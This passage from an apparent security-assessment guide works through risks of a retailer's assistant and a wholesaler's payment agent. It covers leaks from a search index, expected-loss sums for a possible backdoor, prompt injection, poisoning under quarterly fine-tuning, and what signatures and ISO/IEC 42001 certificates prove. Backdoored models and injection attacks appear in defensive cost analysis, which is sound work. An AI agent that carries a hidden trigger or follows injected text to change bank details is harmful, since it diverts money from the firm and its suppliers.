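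The retailer may leak data even without an attack of this kind. A search index often lacks the access rules of the system the documents came from, so a customer's question could return text from another customer's email. The index also needs protection, because someone who can read the stored embeddings may be able to reconstruct the text without querying the model.

The retailer's best option is probably to remove the support emails from the index, leaving only the help pages. Customers could then no longer write to the document store or retrieve each other's emails from it. The assistant might answer unusual questions less well, which the retailer can measure before deciding.

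### The cost of a possible backdoor in the agent

The scores in *FRAME* rank the threats to one system. They don't measure money, and because the method rescales feasibility relative to the other attacks it considers, a score of 6 for the camera and a score of 6 for the agent needn't mean equal losses. To decide how much to spend on the agent, the wholesaler can estimate a yearly loss:

expected loss = p × N × s × t × L

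- p is the probability that the model has a backdoor whose trigger an outsider knows and would use against the wholesaler.
- N is the number of tasks a year, here 50,000.
- s is the share of tasks that an outsider can influence, here 20%, or 10,000 tasks.
- t is the share of those tasks that contain the trigger, here 0.2%, or 20 tasks.
- L is the loss per harmful action, here €25,000, because one changed bank account can divert several payments before a supplier complains.

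If such a backdoor exists and works every time, the loss is 20 × €25,000 = €500,000 a year. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many public models contain backdoors, so p has to be a judgement. One sensible employee might put it at 0.1% and another at 5%, which would make the expected loss €500 or €25,000 a year.

The wholesaler could cut the agent's permissions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's 2026 list advises giving agents fewer tools, limiting what each tool does, and reducing its permissions. The agent would no longer be able to change bank details, and it could pay only accounts that staff have already approved, up to €500 at a time. The payment system would enforce these limits, and staff would handle everything else. If L falls to €500, the loss from a working backdoor falls to €10,000 a year.

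Alternatively, the wholesaler could leave the permissions alone and run thousands more behavioural tests. If they find nothing, p should fall to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

where d is the share of plausible backdoors that the tests would have exposed. Random tests rarely include a rare trigger, as the test-coverage formula shows, so d = 20% is fairly generous.

| Measure | Expected loss if p starts at 0.1% | Expected loss if p starts at 5% | Loss if the backdoor exists |
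|---|---|---|---|
| None | €500 | €25,000 | €500,000 |
| More behavioural tests only | €400 | about €20,200 | €500,000 |
| Fewer permissions only | €10 | €500 | €10,000 |

With p at 5%, tests would have to expose about 98% of plausible backdoors to reduce the expected loss as much as cutting permissions does. Even if every plausible backdoor were of the kind the Microsoft scanner described earlier can find, a clean result would leave an expected loss of about €3,200. The last column also matters because a small firm might survive a loss of €10,000 but not one of €500,000.

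Cutting permissions adds labor costs. If staff then have to handle 6,000 payments a year at two minutes each, the work takes 200 hours and costs €8,000 at €40 an hour. The cut reduces expected losses by €24,500 a year if p is 5%, but by only €490 if p is 0.1%. Considering only the backdoor, the two employees would reasonably disagree about whether the cut is worth €8,000 a year.

Cutting permissions also reduces the loss from prompt injection, which needs no backdoor. Suppose outsiders make 40 attempts a year and 2% succeed, a rate within the range measured in the public competition described earlier. The expected annual loss from injection is 40 × 0.02 × €25,000 = €20,000 with the old permissions and €400 with the new ones. The cut therefore pays for itself at either value of p, and the wholesaler can decide without agreeing on how likely a backdoor is.

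The formula is less reliable for changes in s. If the wholesaler halves the number of tasks that include outside text, a determined attacker may put the trigger into a larger share of the remaining ones. If the trigger is an ordinary phrase that employees use themselves, all 50,000 tasks are exposed, and the loss depends mainly on how quickly somebody notices.

### What quarterly fine-tuning changes

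Suppose the retailer starts fine-tuning its hosted model every quarter on customer conversations. The provider still answers for the base model, but the retailer now trains part of the weights. Any visitor can influence the next version by chatting with the current one. Six rows of the assessment change:

| Row | What changes for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Poisoned training data or a backdoor | The retailer has to control who and what enters the training set, and test every new version. The provider's report on the base model no longer covers the model in use |
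| Fake or altered model files | The retailer has to protect the training set and the fine-tuning process, and record which version came from which data |
| Prompt injection | The retailer has to repeat its tests each quarter, because fine-tuning can change how well the model resists |
| Leaks of training data | The model may memorise names and addresses from conversations. The retailer has to remove them before training and test whether the model reveals any |
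| Leaks of inputs or context data | The retailer has to keep conversations for longer, so a break-in would expose more of them |
| Copying or theft of the model | The tuned model may contain private information or valuable knowledge, so the retailer now has something to lose |

The document store still needs the same controls, as do the web page and the spending cap. The camera and the agent are unaffected.

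Most of the evidence goes out of date every three months, when a new version arrives. OWASP warns that even small changes to a model, prompt or tool can invalidate earlier evidence. The retailer should therefore keep the previous version available, if the provider allows it, and release a new one only after it passes the same tests.

It should also ask whether fine-tuning is necessary. If the aim is to improve the assistant's answers to common questions, staff can write those answers into the help pages, where mistakes are easier to correct.

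### Errors a reviewer should look for

The reviewer should send back any assessment that marks poisoning "not applicable" because no training takes place. At the factory, an assessor who asked who could have influenced the maker's training data would quickly identify the foundry. If the assessor decides that the risk is small, the entry should stay on the list with the reason stated.

A signature can't fill the same gap. Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains that a signature made through its signing service shows that someone logged in under a particular identity and signed the file at a particular time, but not that the person had any right to use the account or that the file is "good".

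Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, say that a signature can cover datasets as well as model files. But a signed dataset can still be poisoned, and information about the sources of training data was planned but not yet included when they wrote. The format also accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create. If the same signature is listed as evidence for both the file row and the poisoning row, a reviewer should accept it only for the file row.

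ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and a certificate covers only the activities in its scope statement. ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), from a certification body, says that the statement should give the organisation's role, its activities and their boundaries, and refer to its list of applicable controls. One of the sample statements covers a platform for checking sales and marketing data, used only by certain managers in those two teams, so a certificate with that scope would provide no evidence about how the company trains models.

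A provider's certificates may not cover the service a deployer uses. AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified*, a list last updated on June 1, 2026, includes Amazon Bedrock, a service for using hosted models, but excludes Bedrock Marketplace, so a customer who chose a model through the Marketplace couldn't rely on those certificates. When AWS announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in November 2024, it named four services. Anthropic lists its certifications for commercial products and refers users of its consumer plans to a separate page, which a firm whose staff use personal accounts would need to check.

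The reviewer should check that the certificate names the same company and service as the contract, covers the right role and is current. Even if all of these match, the certificate is only evidence about how the provider manages its work, so the retailer still needs test results for the model version it uses.

A document store missing from the assessment is harder to notice, because everything in the assessment may be correct. The reviewer should ask for the complete input the model received for one real request, then ask where each part came from and who could have changed it. This would reveal the retailer's old support emails. It would also reveal the notes written by the wholesaler's agent, which an assessor could easily overlook because no employee wrote them. Any part of the input that lacks an owner or a row in the assessment is an omission, even if the weights haven't changed for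 years.
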